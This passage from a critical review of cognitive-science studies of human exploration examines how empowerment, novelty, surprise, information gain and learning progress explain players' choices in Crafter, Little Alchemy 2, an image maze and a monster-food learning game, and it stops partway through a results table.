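Summed empowerment in this study is therefore partly a count of the states in which a player did something. It also measures control, since a state scores higher when several actions there have different, reliable effects. The correlation with achievements can't show which part is responsible for it.

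Information gain has the opposite problem, because it is an average per action. A player who tries ten different things once each and then stops has an average gain of 0.69. A second player who does the same ten things and then repeats one of them another 90 times, perhaps chopping wood for a table and tools, has learned at least as much, but their average is only 0.11. Players in Crafter have to repeat many actions to stay alive and build things, so some of the behaviour that leads to achievements lowers their score on this measure.

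Playing time affects the comparison in the same way. The adults averaged more than 2,700 actions and the children more than 1,300, and far more children quit early, according to the preprint. People who play longer have more chances to reach achievements and find new states, which raises entropy and summed empowerment, while information gain per action tends to fall. The researchers fitted straight lines relating each objective to each score, without adjusting for playing time. Playing time affects the mean achievement score less because it is averaged over episodes.

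Some of these biases work against information gain, which makes its correlation with adult achievement in the 2026 version more interesting. The inventory effect still applies to information gain, however, because new inventories create new combinations of state and action, and the first try of each scores the full 0.69.

A better test would examine single choices. For example, it would check whether a player with two pieces of wood, standing in front of a tree, chose the action expected to yield the most information or the one that would give them more control later. Lidayan and colleagues recorded every action and the complete state of the world at every step, and released the data, so other researchers could run this analysis.

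### Entropy first, empowerment later

In both people and agents, entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Information gain per action fell over time in people, as they used up the easiest discoveries, but stayed higher than in any of the agents. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that entropy may be the main objective early on, when there are many new states to see, and that empowerment becomes more useful later, when players can still learn to control what they have already seen. They propose combining the two in artificial agents.

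The curves would have this shape even if nobody's motives changed. An example would be a player who finds 20 new states in every episode, has spent equal time in each state found so far, and gets one bit of empowerment per state.

| Episodes played | States found | Entropy (bits) | Summed empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4.3 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 5.3 | 40 |
| 4 | 80 | 6.3 | 80 |
| 8 | 160 | 7.3 | 160 |
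| 16 | 320 | 8.3 | 320 |

Entropy depends on the logarithm of the number of states, so it grows as much in the second episode as in episodes nine to sixteen combined. Empowerment is a sum, so it keeps climbing at the same rate. Lidayan and colleagues also found that empowerment rises more steeply among players with high entropy, and the same relationship appears in the last two columns of the table. The Reward agents followed the same general pattern even though their reward never changed, which is another reason to doubt that the pattern reveals a switch from one motive to another.

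The proposal for agents could still be good. Testing it would require an agent that pursues empowerment, both alone and together with entropy, and this study did not have such an agent.

### Children who talked about goals

Some players talked to themselves, and 17 children and 23 adults agreed to audio recording. Children averaged about 16 words of such private speech per minute and adults about 8. The researchers used GPT-3.5, a language model, to identify utterances that expressed a goal, such as "I need meat!", or a question, such as "Can I go in water?" They analyzed only the 10 children and 12 adults with at least five utterances. Goals made up 21% of the children's utterances and 10% of the adults', while questions made up 12 to 13% in both groups.

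Among the 10 children, the share of utterances about goals had a correlation of 0.8 with the mean achievement score (p = 0.005). There was no such link for questions, or for adults. With so few children, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.95. The p-value is also not adjusted for multiple tests. Two kinds of utterance, two age groups and five exploration scores make 20 possible tests, and a strict correction would raise the p-value to 0.10. The workshop version by Du and colleagues had instead reported a strong correlation between children's talk of goals and empowerment. Lidayan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and say it needs a larger, preregistered sample.

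They also point out that stating a goal may help a child explore, or a keen explorer may have more goals to state. If goals do help, they are a possible alternative to all three objectives, since a child who has decided to get stone will head for the mountains whether or not the trip adds entropy, information or control. However, goals and curiosity are hard to separate in speech. For example, the language model classified "um maybe i should just figure out what happens when i die" as a goal.

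## Little Alchemy 2: choices made by 29,493 players

The totals computed for Atari and Crafter players don't show why anyone took a particular action. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) studied individual choices. They analysed 4,691,033 combinations that people tried in Little Alchemy 2, an online game about mixing things together, and concluded that players favoured combinations that would let them make many more things later. This is stronger evidence for empowerment than either of the earlier studies provides, but much of the measured effect could come from a simpler preference for combinations that work.

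Jakub Koziol released Little Alchemy 2 in 2017, and people had downloaded it more than ten million times by August 2021. A player starts with earth, fire, water and air, and combines two elements at a time, or an element with itself. If the combination works, the result stays in the player's inventory permanently, and the player can use it in later combinations. The recipes mostly follow common sense. Fire and earth make lava, lava and sea make primordial soup, and some steps later clay and life make a human. There are 720 elements in all, including cookie dough and Frankenstein's Monster.

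Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs of elements produce something, or about one in 75. But all ten pairs of the starting elements do, according to *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025), in which language models played the same game. Random guessing succeeds less often as the inventory grows, so players increasingly need some idea of which elements combine.

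With Koziol's help, the researchers collected anonymous records of 29,493 unpaid players who started between 1 and 21 June 2019, and removed repeated combinations. Players averaged 158 combinations and 51 elements. Most quit fairly early, but 563 tried more than 1,000 combinations, and nine found all 720 elements.

Psychologists usually study exploration with "bandit" tasks, in which a person picks repeatedly from a few options with unknown payoffs. Picking one option never changes what the person can pick next, so researchers can't use these tasks to test whether people seek empowerment. In Little Alchemy 2, every discovery adds options. The game also reduces the disadvantage newcomers have in seeking empowerment, because they already know a good deal about things like clay and fire.

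### Scoring a combination

Brändle and colleagues define an element's empowerment as the number of different elements it can produce in combination with any element in the game. Human leads to 83 others, including hacker, love and ninja, while alien leads only to the UFO. A combination takes the value of its result, so clay with life, which makes human, has a value of 83, and space with life, which makes alien, has a value of 1. A pair that produces nothing has a value of 0.

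This count is a simplified measure related to Klyubin's channel capacity, and both would rank human above alien. But the count includes partners the player hasn't found yet and results the player already has.

Players don't know the recipes, so the true counts cannot describe what they were thinking. Asking people to judge every possible pair was not feasible either. The researchers therefore trained two neural networks to stand in for a player's intuitions. One estimates how likely a pair is to work, and the other estimates what it would make. The value of combining A and B is

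E(A, B) = P(works) · Σ P(result = i) · E(i)

where the sum runs over all 720 elements. E(i) is the number of different elements that i leads to, counting only combinations to which the network gives at least an even chance of working.

For example, a pair might have a 60% chance of working and, if it works, a 70% chance of making a human and a 30% chance of making an alien. With the true counts for human (83) and alien (1), its value is 0.6 × (0.7 × 83 + 0.3 × 1), or about 35. A pair that is certain to make an alien has a value of only 1, which is less than the 1.66 for a pair with just a 2% chance of making a human.

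The networks' input was each element's name, without its picture. A language tool trained on Wikipedia turned each name into a list of 300 numbers, with similar numbers for words that have similar uses. The researchers trained the networks on part of the game's real recipes and used them to score the rest. They repeated this over ten splits so that every pair was scored by networks that had not been trained on it. The resulting element values correlated at 0.83 with the true counts.

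The values therefore still depend on the true game tree. The networks were trained on a large sample of Koziol's recipes, whereas a newcomer has only general knowledge. Brändle and colleagues reply that the predictions matched people's intuitions in a separate validation experiment, and that players share these intuitions even though a single designer wrote the recipes. This is reassuring about the average player, but the values also stay fixed throughout the game. A real player who has just made several things out of metal presumably rates metal more highly afterward.

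The main rival to empowerment in the study is uncertainty, which the researchers calculate from how often a player has used an element:

U(e) = √( log T / (t + 1) )

T is the number of combinations the player has tried so far, t is the number of times the player has chosen element e, and the logarithm is natural. At trial 100, an element the player has never used scores √4.61, or 2.15, and one used nine times scores √0.461, or 0.68. The value of a pair is the sum of its two elements' scores, so two unused elements score 4.29 together.

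Despite its name, this quantity is closer to novelty than to information gain, because it depends only on counts and ignores how much the player could learn from a pair. The difference matters in a game where most pairs fail. If a player thinks a pair has a one-in-75 chance of working, the outcome has only 0.10 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1 bit for a pair with even odds. A player seeking information would therefore favour plausible pairs, much like a player seeking empowerment, but the counting formula does not capture this preference.

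### What separated chosen pairs from random ones

A player with 51 elements has 1,326 pairs to choose from, and the number keeps growing. To keep the analysis manageable, Brändle and colleagues set each pair that a player tried against one pair drawn at random from those the player could have tried at that moment. A logistic regression then predicted which of the two was the real choice. Leaving out the terms for how long the person had been playing, it has the form

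P(real choice) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₁ · ΔE − β₂ · ΔU))

where ΔE and ΔU are the differences between the two pairs in empowerment and uncertainty.

The best-fitting model used both quantities, with a weight of 0.38 for empowerment and 0.22 for uncertainty. If two pairs are equally uncertain and one is one unit higher in empowerment, on the regression's scale, the model gives that pair a 59% chance of being the real choice. A one-unit difference in uncertainty, with empowerment equal, gives 55%. With over four million choices, even tiny weights are statistically significant, so the size of a weight is more informative than its p-value.

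Players also tended to reuse elements they had just used, a recency effect with a weight of 1.76. Part of this effect comes from the screen layout, because elements stay in the play area after a failed attempt and are the easiest to reach. In an experimental version without a play area, the weight was still 0.68. Recency doesn't explain the preference for empowerment, which had a weight of 0.40 when the regression included recency.

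The weight for uncertainty is less certain, because Brändle and colleagues could not fully separate uncertainty-guided choice from random choice in their model recovery analyses. Their simulations suggest that using every element about equally often leads to much the same attempts as choosing at random. Across 1,000 runs of 200 attempts each, with no repeated combinations, the artificial player that sought uncertainty discovered barely more than the one that chose at random.

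Human players did better than both of these and worse than a simulated empowerment-seeker that knew the true recipes. The researchers think people may mix strategies. But the empowerment-seeker did better because it had the recipes, which no human player had, and people would beat random choice under almost any motive that let them use common sense.

### Did players only want combinations that work?

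Most random pairs make no sense, so a person who tries only sensible pairs will differ from the random draws on any measure that includes the chance of success. Empowerment includes it, because its formula multiplies everything else by P(works).

Suppose a player wants combinations to work but doesn't care what they produce. Half of this player's attempts succeed, compared with one in 75 random pairs, and in both cases successful results lead to ten further elements on average. The player's choices then have an average empowerment of 5, compared with 0.13 for random pairs. A regression would therefore show a strong preference for empowerment, even though the player only cares whether combinations work.

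Brändle and colleagues acknowledge that a model using only P(works) described players well. They tried to remove success from the comparison in two ways. One was to draw the random pair from the working pairs when the player's choice had worked and from the failing pairs when it had failed, so that the two pairs never differed in success. Empowerment, now calculated from the true recipes, still predicted choices, but its weight was only 0.08. Adding uncertainty reduced the weight to 0.07, and adding recency reduced it to 0.06.

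A weight of 0.08 means that a one-unit advantage raises the probability from 50% to 52%. The large drop from 0.38 suggests that success accounts for most of the original effect, although the comparison is inexact because the 0.38 came from the networks' estimates.

For the other analysis, the researchers trained a new model directly on the empowerment values of successful combinations, so its output no longer contained the chance of success. They put this measure into the regression alongside P(works). Its weight was 0.12, and 0.13 when they also included uncertainty or recency.

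These results count against the idea that players cared only about success, but they don't rule it out. The matched comparison controls for whether pairs worked, but not for how likely they looked to work. Every failing pair has a true empowerment of zero, so the 0.08 comes entirely from successful choices. A player who cared only about success would choose an obvious recipe over an obscure one. Obvious recipes may tend to make ordinary things, and ordinary things may tend to have more uses in the game. If so, this player would end up with more empowering elements without trying to. Including P(works) in the regression corrects for this only to the extent that the network's estimate matches the player's own.

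In the abstract of their preprint, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2022) mentioned only players' drive to create empowering objects. In the abstract of the 2023 published version, which has the same title, they added that players try to produce successful outcomes, and classed this as a motivation grounded in external reward.

That label is debatable. The game awards no points for a working combination, and the player usually gets an element they have never had before. A player who seeks success is therefore close to a novelty-seeker who uses common sense to guess which combinations will produce new elements. If so, the strongest alternative to empowerment in the study is itself an intrinsic objective. The uncertainty formula does not represent this objective, because it counts how often a player has used an element and does not predict whether the result will be new.

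### Using new elements and playing on

Players often used a new element immediately after creating it, especially if it led to many others. The slope relating immediate use to empowerment was 0.47 for people and 0.04 for simulated random play. Brändle and colleagues take this as a sign that people recognise empowering elements. They probably do, but this does not show that they want empowerment for its own sake. "Human" takes part in far more recipes than "alien", so it is also the better choice for a player who only wants the next combination to work.

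Decisions to stop playing are harder to explain by success alone. Players were more likely to continue if the elements they had created in the previous two trials had high empowerment (0.41), but less likely to continue if those trials had been successful (−0.31). Both effects held after controlling for the number of trials and inventory size, and whether the analysis covered only the previous trial or as many as five. These results suggest that players would rather stop just after discovering an element that can't be used to make new ones than after a run of failures.

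If past hits kept people interested, success should have had the opposite effect. Expected hits could still keep them interested, because a player who has just made a human has many easy discoveries ahead. Factors other than empowerment may also make games worth continuing. In *Understanding Fun*, Braendle (2025) describes a later project on players' preferences in three large sets of game data, which found signs of learning progress and two other factors.

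### The same recipes without the meaning

If players rely on their knowledge of the world, they should explore differently when they can't use it. To test this, Brändle and colleagues built two small games from the recipes of Little Alchemy 1, the predecessor of Little Alchemy 2, with 345 elements to discover. In Tiny Alchemy, 97 people saw the normal names and pictures. In Tiny Pixels, 98 people played with the same recipes but saw pictures with scrambled pixels and nonsense names such as "Vode" and "Froint".

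| | Tiny Alchemy | Tiny Pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of trials | 466 | 159 |
| Average number of elements | 89 | 28 |
| Slope of immediate use on empowerment | 0.42 | −0.05 |
| Effect of recent empowerment on continuing | 0.64 | 0.27 (not significant) |
| Weight of empowerment in choices | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Weight of uncertainty in choices | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The preference for empowerment disappeared in Tiny Pixels, where its weight was slightly negative, while the weight of uncertainty was the same in both games. This rules out the possibility that the structure of the recipes or the use of random pairs was enough to produce the empowerment effect in the main result, since Tiny Pixels should then have shown one too.

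Brändle and colleagues conclude that removing the names' meaning eliminates the drive for empowerment, but the data support only the weaker claim that players could no longer act on such a drive if they had it. Players can't aim to make the "human" element when they can't tell which pair might produce it. Scrambling the names also hides which pairs are likely to work, so players who only wanted successful combinations would have changed their behavior in the same way. The experiment shows that the effect depends on what players already know, but it doesn't help determine whether they wanted empowerment or success.

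Payment also complicates the comparison. The researchers paid participants in both small games 10 US cents for each element they discovered and let them play for up to two hours. Players earned an average of about $9 in Tiny Alchemy and less than $3 in Tiny Pixels, which may partly explain why Tiny Pixels players left sooner. No unpaid game used meaningless elements, so the study cannot show how people explore such elements purely out of interest.

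Paid players of Tiny Alchemy behaved much like unpaid players of the original game. This is a replication, but it also raises doubt about whether the players' motivation was intrinsic. A player who earns 10 cents per discovery has a financial reason to make elements that lead to more discoveries. An unpaid player who wants to complete the collection also has a reason to make them. Both would seek empowerment as a means to something else, which makes the motive extrinsic by Oudeyer and Kaplan's criterion. Their choices could look exactly like those of a player who enjoys having possibilities.

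Players' own goals raise a related difficulty, which Brändle and colleagues mention but leave for later work. A player trying to make a solar cell will take a different path from one trying to make chicken soup. Both may still choose useful elements along the way, because those elements appear in many recipes.

### A similar game in which the effect did not appear

Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025), in *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, tested 1,243 people in another combining game, again with and without meaningful items. Some players saw recognisable pictures and others saw abstract symbols. They started with six items, such as a stone and a branch, and could discover 178 more by combining up to three at a time. Some worked alone, and others in groups of six whose members could look at each other's discoveries. Everyone had about ten minutes and earned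 a bonus based on their discoveries.

Like Brändle and colleagues, they compared each real attempt with random alternatives. They tested empowerment along with many other possible influences and found no clear evidence for it. They suggest that the structure of the task or the direct reward may explain this result. Payment alone is unlikely to explain it, since Tiny Alchemy players also earned money for each discovery.

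The game's structure is a more likely explanation. Its items form eleven levels, each reached from earlier levels, and 144 of the 184 items are in the last two. Levels two to eight contain two to seven items each. So for much of a ten-minute session, a player has few discoveries to choose from and little opportunity to favor the more empowering ones.

Some other results fit the success-only account. With recognisable pictures, people tended to combine items with dissimilar meanings, as working recipes in this game usually do. For example, a sharp stone and a stick make an axe. Yaman and colleagues measured this preference only in failed attempts, so even people's mistakes resembled working recipes, which suggests that they were aiming for success. After a success, people with recognisable pictures also tended to try items similar to the ones they had just used. The fixed values in the Little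 Alchemy study leave out this kind of learning during play.

People in both conditions preferred uncertain options, and this preference was stronger when the items had no meaning. Those who worked alone with abstract symbols made no more discoveries than programs that combined items at random. As in Tiny Pixels, people without useful knowledge still explored but showed little sign of foresight.

Lidayan and colleagues cite a study by Melnikoff and colleagues in which adults maximised empowerment. Empowerment was also associated with "flow", the feeling of mastering something effortlessly. So the lack of an effect in one combining game is not a reason to drop empowerment, though it does show that the Little Alchemy result doesn't automatically carry over to a game with similar rules.

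### Children in Little Alchemy

In *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists* (2024), Brändle, Kessler and colleagues found that children were less likely than adults to use an empowerment strategy in Little Alchemy and relied more on uncertainty. The difference shrank with age.

Differences in knowledge could have produced this result. A child who doesn't know what metal is good for can't choose it for its potential, just as adults couldn't in Tiny Pixels. The researchers therefore ran a follow-up experiment and concluded that children and adults did use different strategies, and not because they differed in their knowledge of the elements.

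Children's greater reliance on uncertainty is harder to interpret. The researchers could not fully separate uncertainty-guided choice from random choice in the adult data, and the same problem may affect the comparison with children. A child who often combines elements at random would use neglected ones more than an adult who keeps returning to a few promising elements, whether or not the child was curious about the neglected ones.

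In Crafter, by contrast, children with higher empowerment also got further in the game. The two findings are compatible because the Crafter totals measure how much control a child ended up with, while the Little Alchemy analysis concerns what the child chose. Children also seem able to recognise control. Lidayan and colleagues cite an experiment by Yiu and colleagues in which both children and adults used empowerment as a clue to what causes what.

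## A 61-state image maze: novelty against information gain and surprise

Players of Little Alchemy could often guess what an element would be good for. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, removed this advantage in two experiments by having people search a maze of images in which nothing about an image showed where it led. They fitted complete models of the player to every choice, and the novelty model fit best in both experiments. In the second, people also kept returning to a part of the maze where outcomes were random and there was nothing to find. However, these people were searching for a goal, and the researchers did not test empowerment or learning progress.

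### A maze without chance

In *Novelty is not surprise* (2021), Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues asked 12 people to find a goal image in a maze of ten other images. Four grey disks appeared below each image, and clicking one brought up the next image. Seven of the images formed a path to the goal. On each of these, one disk led a step forward, two led to one of three trap images, and one left the player in place. The only way out of a trap led back to the start of the path. Reaching the goal by choosing disks at random would take about 10,000 clicks. People needed 118 on average the first time, although nothing told them whether they were getting closer.

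Players in this maze fall into the traps so often that the trap images soon become familiar, while the images near the goal stay rare. Seeking novelty therefore leads players toward the goal without their knowing where it is. The best novelty-seeking model predicted 51% of people's clicks before they first reached the goal, compared with 46% for the best surprise-seeking model and 25% for guessing.

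People may learn from surprise without seeking it. After five rounds, the researchers swapped two images on the path without telling anyone. People adapted quickly, and the model could match them only if surprising outcomes made it learn faster, sometimes at eight or more times its usual rate.

Twelve people is a small sample, and novelty, surprise and information gain would all lead a player out of the maze's traps. Xu and colleagues did not claim that novelty always drives exploration. They thought that people asked to draw an accurate map might seek uncertainty instead. They also predicted that people who had found one goal but expected a better one would spend a lot of time in any novelty-rich part of the maze.

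### Fifty random images

*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction in a maze of 61 images, three of which were goals. Of the other 58 images, six formed the path to the goals, two were traps, and 50 made up the random part. Each of these 58 images had three disks.

On the fourth image of the path, one disk was the entrance to the random part and led to any of its 50 images with equal probability. On each random image, two disks led to another random image and the third led back to the path. The exit disk was always in the same position, so players who noticed this could leave whenever they liked. To make sure everyone saw the random part, the researchers used the first disk each player clicked on the fourth image as the entrance.

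The researchers told players that the three goals were worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and that they had to find a goal five times. They did not say how many images there were or whether any outcomes were random. Every player found the same goal all five times, because the last step of the path led to the other two only about once in 100 million tries. The value of this goal differed between players. Those who got 2 francs had good reason to look for a better goal, while those who got 4 francs knew there wasn't one.

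The analysis covers 57 of the 63 participants, with 21 in the 2-franc group, 19 in the 3-franc group and 17 in the 4-franc group. Two of the others did not finish. The researchers excluded the remaining four for taking more than three times as many actions as their group's average after the first round, which they saw as a sign of inattention. Three of these four were in the 4-franc group. The rule is awkward for a study of excessive exploration because it removes the people who wandered most. If they were exploring rather than inattentive, the published figures understate the effect.

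### Why the random part separates the objectives

Novelty in this study depends on the share of all visits that went to an image:

novelty(s) = −log p(s)

Suppose a player has made 300 moves, a third of them spread evenly over the 50 random images and the rest spread evenly over the other eight. The player has seen each random image twice and each of the others 25 times. Under the researchers' counting rule, each random image then has a novelty of 6.9 bits and each of the others 3.8 bits. After 3,000 moves in the same proportions, the values are 7.2 and 3.6 bits. The difference has grown slightly because each visit to the random part makes only one of its 50 images more familiar.

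Surprise doesn't fade either, just as it didn't for button 3 in the three-button game. Once the player knows the odds, every jump to a random image still carries 5.6 bits of surprise. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) proves in a related setting that rewards for rarely seen observations and rewards for surprise can both keep an agent at a random display that teaches it nothing.

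Information gain does fade. After 100 clicks on the entrance disk, spread evenly over the 50 images, the next click yields about 0.003 bits, falling to about 0.00003 bits after 1,000 clicks.

To check that the maze works as intended, Modirshanechi and colleagues simulated 500 players for each objective. These players pursued only that objective, ignoring money, and remembered everything. Another 500 simulated players clicked at random.

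| Simulated player | Median actions to find the first goal | Search length in rounds 2 to 5 | Time spent in the random part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks information gain | 57 | Falls | Falls |
| Seeks novelty | 68 | Rises | Rises |
| Seeks surprise | 74 | Rises | Rises |
| Clicks at random | 236 | Flat | Small and flat |

By the fifth round, more than half of the simulated surprise-seekers failed to leave the random part within 3,000 actions. The simulated seekers of information gain found the first goal fastest and then stopped seeking out the random part, so the researchers call seeking information gain optimal and seeking novelty suboptimal. A 2023 conference poster, *Novelty drives human exploration even when it is suboptimal*, presents these simulations as predictions made before the data, though the researchers did not preregister the study.

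### What people did

In the first round, people got better at avoiding the traps and more interested in the random part. From the first half to the second, the share of time they spent in the traps fell by about 14 percentage points, and the share in the random part rose by about as much.

From the second round on, players could return to the known goal or look for a better one. The less the known goal was worth, the longer they searched and the more of that time they spent in the random part (both correlations were about −0.5). Some members of the 4-franc group still explored the random part, although they had nothing to gain and exploring took time. The program paused twice on every move, for 0.7 to 1.7 seconds each time, so a hundred extra moves added about four minutes of waiting.

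The 2-franc group searched for about as long in the fifth round as in the second. The correlation between round and search length was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.37). It was −0.57 for the simulated seekers of information gain, so people clearly did not behave like them. People didn't quite match the simulated novelty-seekers either, whose searches got longer. Random clicking also produces a flat trend, but people reached the goal in far fewer actions than the random clickers and spent much more of their time in the random part. The evidence for a flat trend is moderate, as the data are only 3.7 times more probable with no trend than with one.

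Confusion is unlikely to be the main reason people kept wandering. At the end, the researchers gave them a sheet with some of the images and asked them to draw the connections. At least 75% of people drew each link on the route from the traps to the end of the path, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole route. The 2-franc group, which had wandered most, also had the highest average map score. The sheet included one of the random images, which 28% of people correctly linked to the fourth image on the path. Half of those people had never made that move, so they had apparently understood that the entrance could lead to any of the random images, and had not just memorised connections.

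### Four models of the same player

These patterns show that people did not behave like ideal information-seekers, but real people forget and also want money. The fitted models allow for both. Each one has two value systems that learn side by side. One estimates the money that each disk will eventually bring (Q_ext), and the other estimates the intrinsic reward (Q_int). Both combine planning on a learned map with habits built up by trial and error. A softmax rule then turns the weighted sum into a choice:

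P(a) ∝ exp(β_ext · Q_ext(a) + β_int · Q_int(a))

Suppose that on the fourth image, the disk leading forward has a money value of 2 and a novelty value of 1, while the entrance to the random part has values of 1 and 3. If both weights are 1, the totals are 3 and 4, and the player chooses the random part 73% of the time, ignoring the disk that leads to a trap. If the weight on novelty drops to 0.25, the totals are 2.25 and 1.75, and the player goes forward 62% of the time.

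The researchers let the weights change after the first round and differ between the three reward groups. Every model could therefore account for the 2-franc group exploring more than the 4-franc group, so the best model was the one that best predicted where people would explore.

Three of the models differed only in their intrinsic reward, which was novelty, surprise or information gain. The fourth had no intrinsic reward and represented a player who only wants money. It explored because it started with high estimates of the reward from untried disks, and it lowered them as the disks yielded no money.

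Modirshanechi and colleagues compared the models by cross-validation. They fitted each one to two thirds of the people and scored it on the remaining third, rotating until everyone had been in the test group. Novelty was the most probable model for most people, with information gain second. Novelty also came first within each reward group. The value of the known goal seems to have affected how much people explored more than how they explored.

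To check model recovery, the researchers simulated groups of 60 players from each model, and the fitting procedure always identified the right one. But the test was a little easier than the real task, because they started each parameter search from the values already fitted to the human data.

They also simulated 1,500 players from each fitted model and compared them with people on 43 statistics, such as time spent in the traps and how often players chose each kind of disk. The novelty model was the most accurate overall, although the researchers say its match was far from perfect and the other two intrinsic rewards reproduced several broad patterns. The exclusion rules that removed 10% of people removed 13% of the simulated novelty-seekers, 18% of the information-seekers, 35% of the surprise-seekers and 42% of the players without an intrinsic reward. Including the outliers did not change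 the main conclusions.

The novelty model predicted more than 40% of people's next actions in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. The increase is weak evidence that people sought novelty, because by the fifth round they knew the way to the goal and the money system could predict many of their moves. The researchers report this measure only for the novelty model, so it shows that the model predicts better than guessing but not that it predicts better than its rivals.

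### How far the result reaches

The winning model has 27 free parameters, a lot for a psychological theory. The surprise and information-gain models also have 27, so the number of parameters can't explain why novelty beat them. But a model this flexible can predict behaviour well without working the way people do. The researchers accept this and describe their models as "data-summarization tools rather than formal cognitive theories". The preprint, *Even if suboptimal, novelty drives human exploration*, called novelty "the dominant drive" in the experiment, but the published paper more cautiously calls it a candidate.

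The preprint also suggested that people might seek novelty, even when it serves them badly, because it takes little computation. A novelty-seeker needs only one count for each image, whereas an information-seeker has to track where each of 174 disks leads. This explanation is plausible for a player who relies on habit, as Xu and colleagues found people mostly did in the smaller maze. It is less convincing for the winning model, because its planning half already tracks where the disks lead.

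A more serious worry is that the players were looking for money. Someone who has found the 2-franc goal and believes that a 4-franc goal exists might search for it in the random part, because unfamiliar images keep turning up there. After 100 random draws, a player will on average have missed about seven of the 50 images, and seeing all of them takes about 225 draws. So people could reasonably have thought that the better goal was still hidden there. The model without intrinsic reward represents this kind of hope, and it lost the model comparison. But it treats every rarely tried disk as a possible route to the better goal. A person might instead reason that the goal is most likely to be in the part with so many images, and none of the four models can represent that reasoning.

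This explanation doesn't work for the 4-franc group, which had no better goal to hope for, yet novelty best predicted its behavior too. This group is therefore the best evidence for a truly intrinsic motive, although it had only 17 members and only some of them kept exploring. Modirshanechi and colleagues say it is unclear whether the same motives drive the search for a goal and exploration without any reward. So we can't assume the result applies to a person who opens an unfamiliar game with nothing to win.

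Some evidence suggests that people are similarly drawn to new options in a much simpler task. *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* describes an experiment by Gershman and Niv in which people chose a new option in more than 40% of trials, even though the familiar option was rewarded 50% of the time and their experience suggested that the new one would be rewarded only 20% of the time.

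The random part also differs from the screen of static that gave the noisy TV problem its name, because players clicked and each click brought up a distinct image. The researchers compare this to switching television channels or scrolling through videos on social media, and point out that machine-learning researchers have used a similar version of the problem. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show whether the unpredictable outcomes or the rarely seen images attracted people, since the random part contained both. A random part with only two images would keep the unpredictability and remove most of the novelty, while a fixed sequence of 50 images would do the reverse. Until someone runs such an experiment, the safest conclusion is that people are drawn to randomness when it keeps showing them things they have seldom seen. The model comparison suggests that the seldom-seen images matter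 more than the unpredictability.

The result against information gain depends on what the player is assumed to be learning. The fitted model treats each disk on each image as a separate thing to learn, so the random part contains 100 unpredictable disks plus the entrance. A person may need only a dozen clicks to conclude that everything in there is random, and the map drawings suggest that some people did generalise in this way. An information-seeker who generalised would lose interest even sooner than the simulated ones, which makes the persistence of the 2-franc group harder to explain as a search for information about how the maze works. Forgetting has the opposite effect, because a forgetful player always has something to relearn. The fitted model includes forgetting, which could have kept an information-seeker in the random part for longer, but information gain still predicted people's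 behaviour less well than novelty did.

Modirshanechi and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold for other definitions of novelty, information gain and surprise, provided that novelty measures how rare a state is and information gain vanishes with experience. They did not fit a model with a preference for moderate novelty, which Berlyne proposed and *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information* still describes as the human pattern. In the model they fitted, a rarer image is always more rewarding.

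The study did not directly test how well learning progress predicts people's choices. The researchers group measures of progress with information gain because both vanish when there is nothing left to learn, so they would expect learning progress to fail in the same way. That expectation is reasonable only for the random part of the maze in the long run.

Empowerment also makes a clear prediction in this maze. On every image along the path, the three disks lead to three different results, so the player's one-step empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. On a random image, two of the disks do the same thing, so it is only 1 bit. A player who knew the maze and sought this simple form of empowerment would stay out of the random part. Many people did the opposite, which counts against empowerment as the main motive in this maze, although nobody has fitted it to their choices.

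## Free choice among learning activities: the case for learning progress

People in the image maze kept returning to a region where they had nothing to learn, which seems to conflict with the idea that people seek learning progress. The studies that support this idea use a different kind of task, in which people switch freely among a few activities and researchers record how well they do at each. These studies provide fairly good evidence that changes in performance help predict what people choose, but weaker evidence that people seek improvement for its own sake, since someone who likes novelty or being right would make many of the same choices.

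### Progress and difficulty

A learner with limited time has to decide what to practise. *The Curious U* (Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2025) compares three theories of how to choose well and finds that they largely agree that the learner should practise whatever currently adds most to their total competence. This steers the learner away from activities they have already mastered and activities nobody can learn, because neither offers any improvement.

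Many experiments have found that people are most curious about things of intermediate difficulty, and researchers often read this as a sign of progress-seeking. Whether it is one depends on the shape of the learning curve. Let b be competence, from 0 to 1, and α the speed of learning. If competence rises quickly at first and then levels off, as in b = 1 − e^(−αt), progress is

α · (1 − b)

which is highest at the very beginning, so a progress-seeker should always pick the least practised activity. If the curve is S-shaped, progress is

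α · b · (1 − b)

which peaks when b is 0.5. Only in this case does a progress-seeker prefer intermediate difficulty.

Someone who likes succeeding half the time could predict coin tosses forever, which is the noisy TV problem again. A progress-seeker would eventually stop, but only after noticing that their score is not improving. This takes time because they have to compare two stretches of noisy performance, and if the stretches are short, most of the difference between them is luck.

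### Guessing what monsters eat

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) analysed the choices of 382 people who played an online game with four families of monsters. In each round, a person picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out at once whether the guess was right. After 15 compulsory rounds with each family, people chose freely for 250 rounds. Everyone received $1 regardless of their score.

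The researchers told 196 of these people to learn as much as they could about all four families and warned them of a test at the end. The other 186 got no goal. The last two columns show how each group divided its free rounds.

| Family | What decides the food | With a learning goal | Without a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | The only feature that varies | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| Second easiest | One of two features that vary | 19.3% | 21.4% |
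| Hardest learnable | Two features in combination | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | Nothing | 36.9% | 23.4% |

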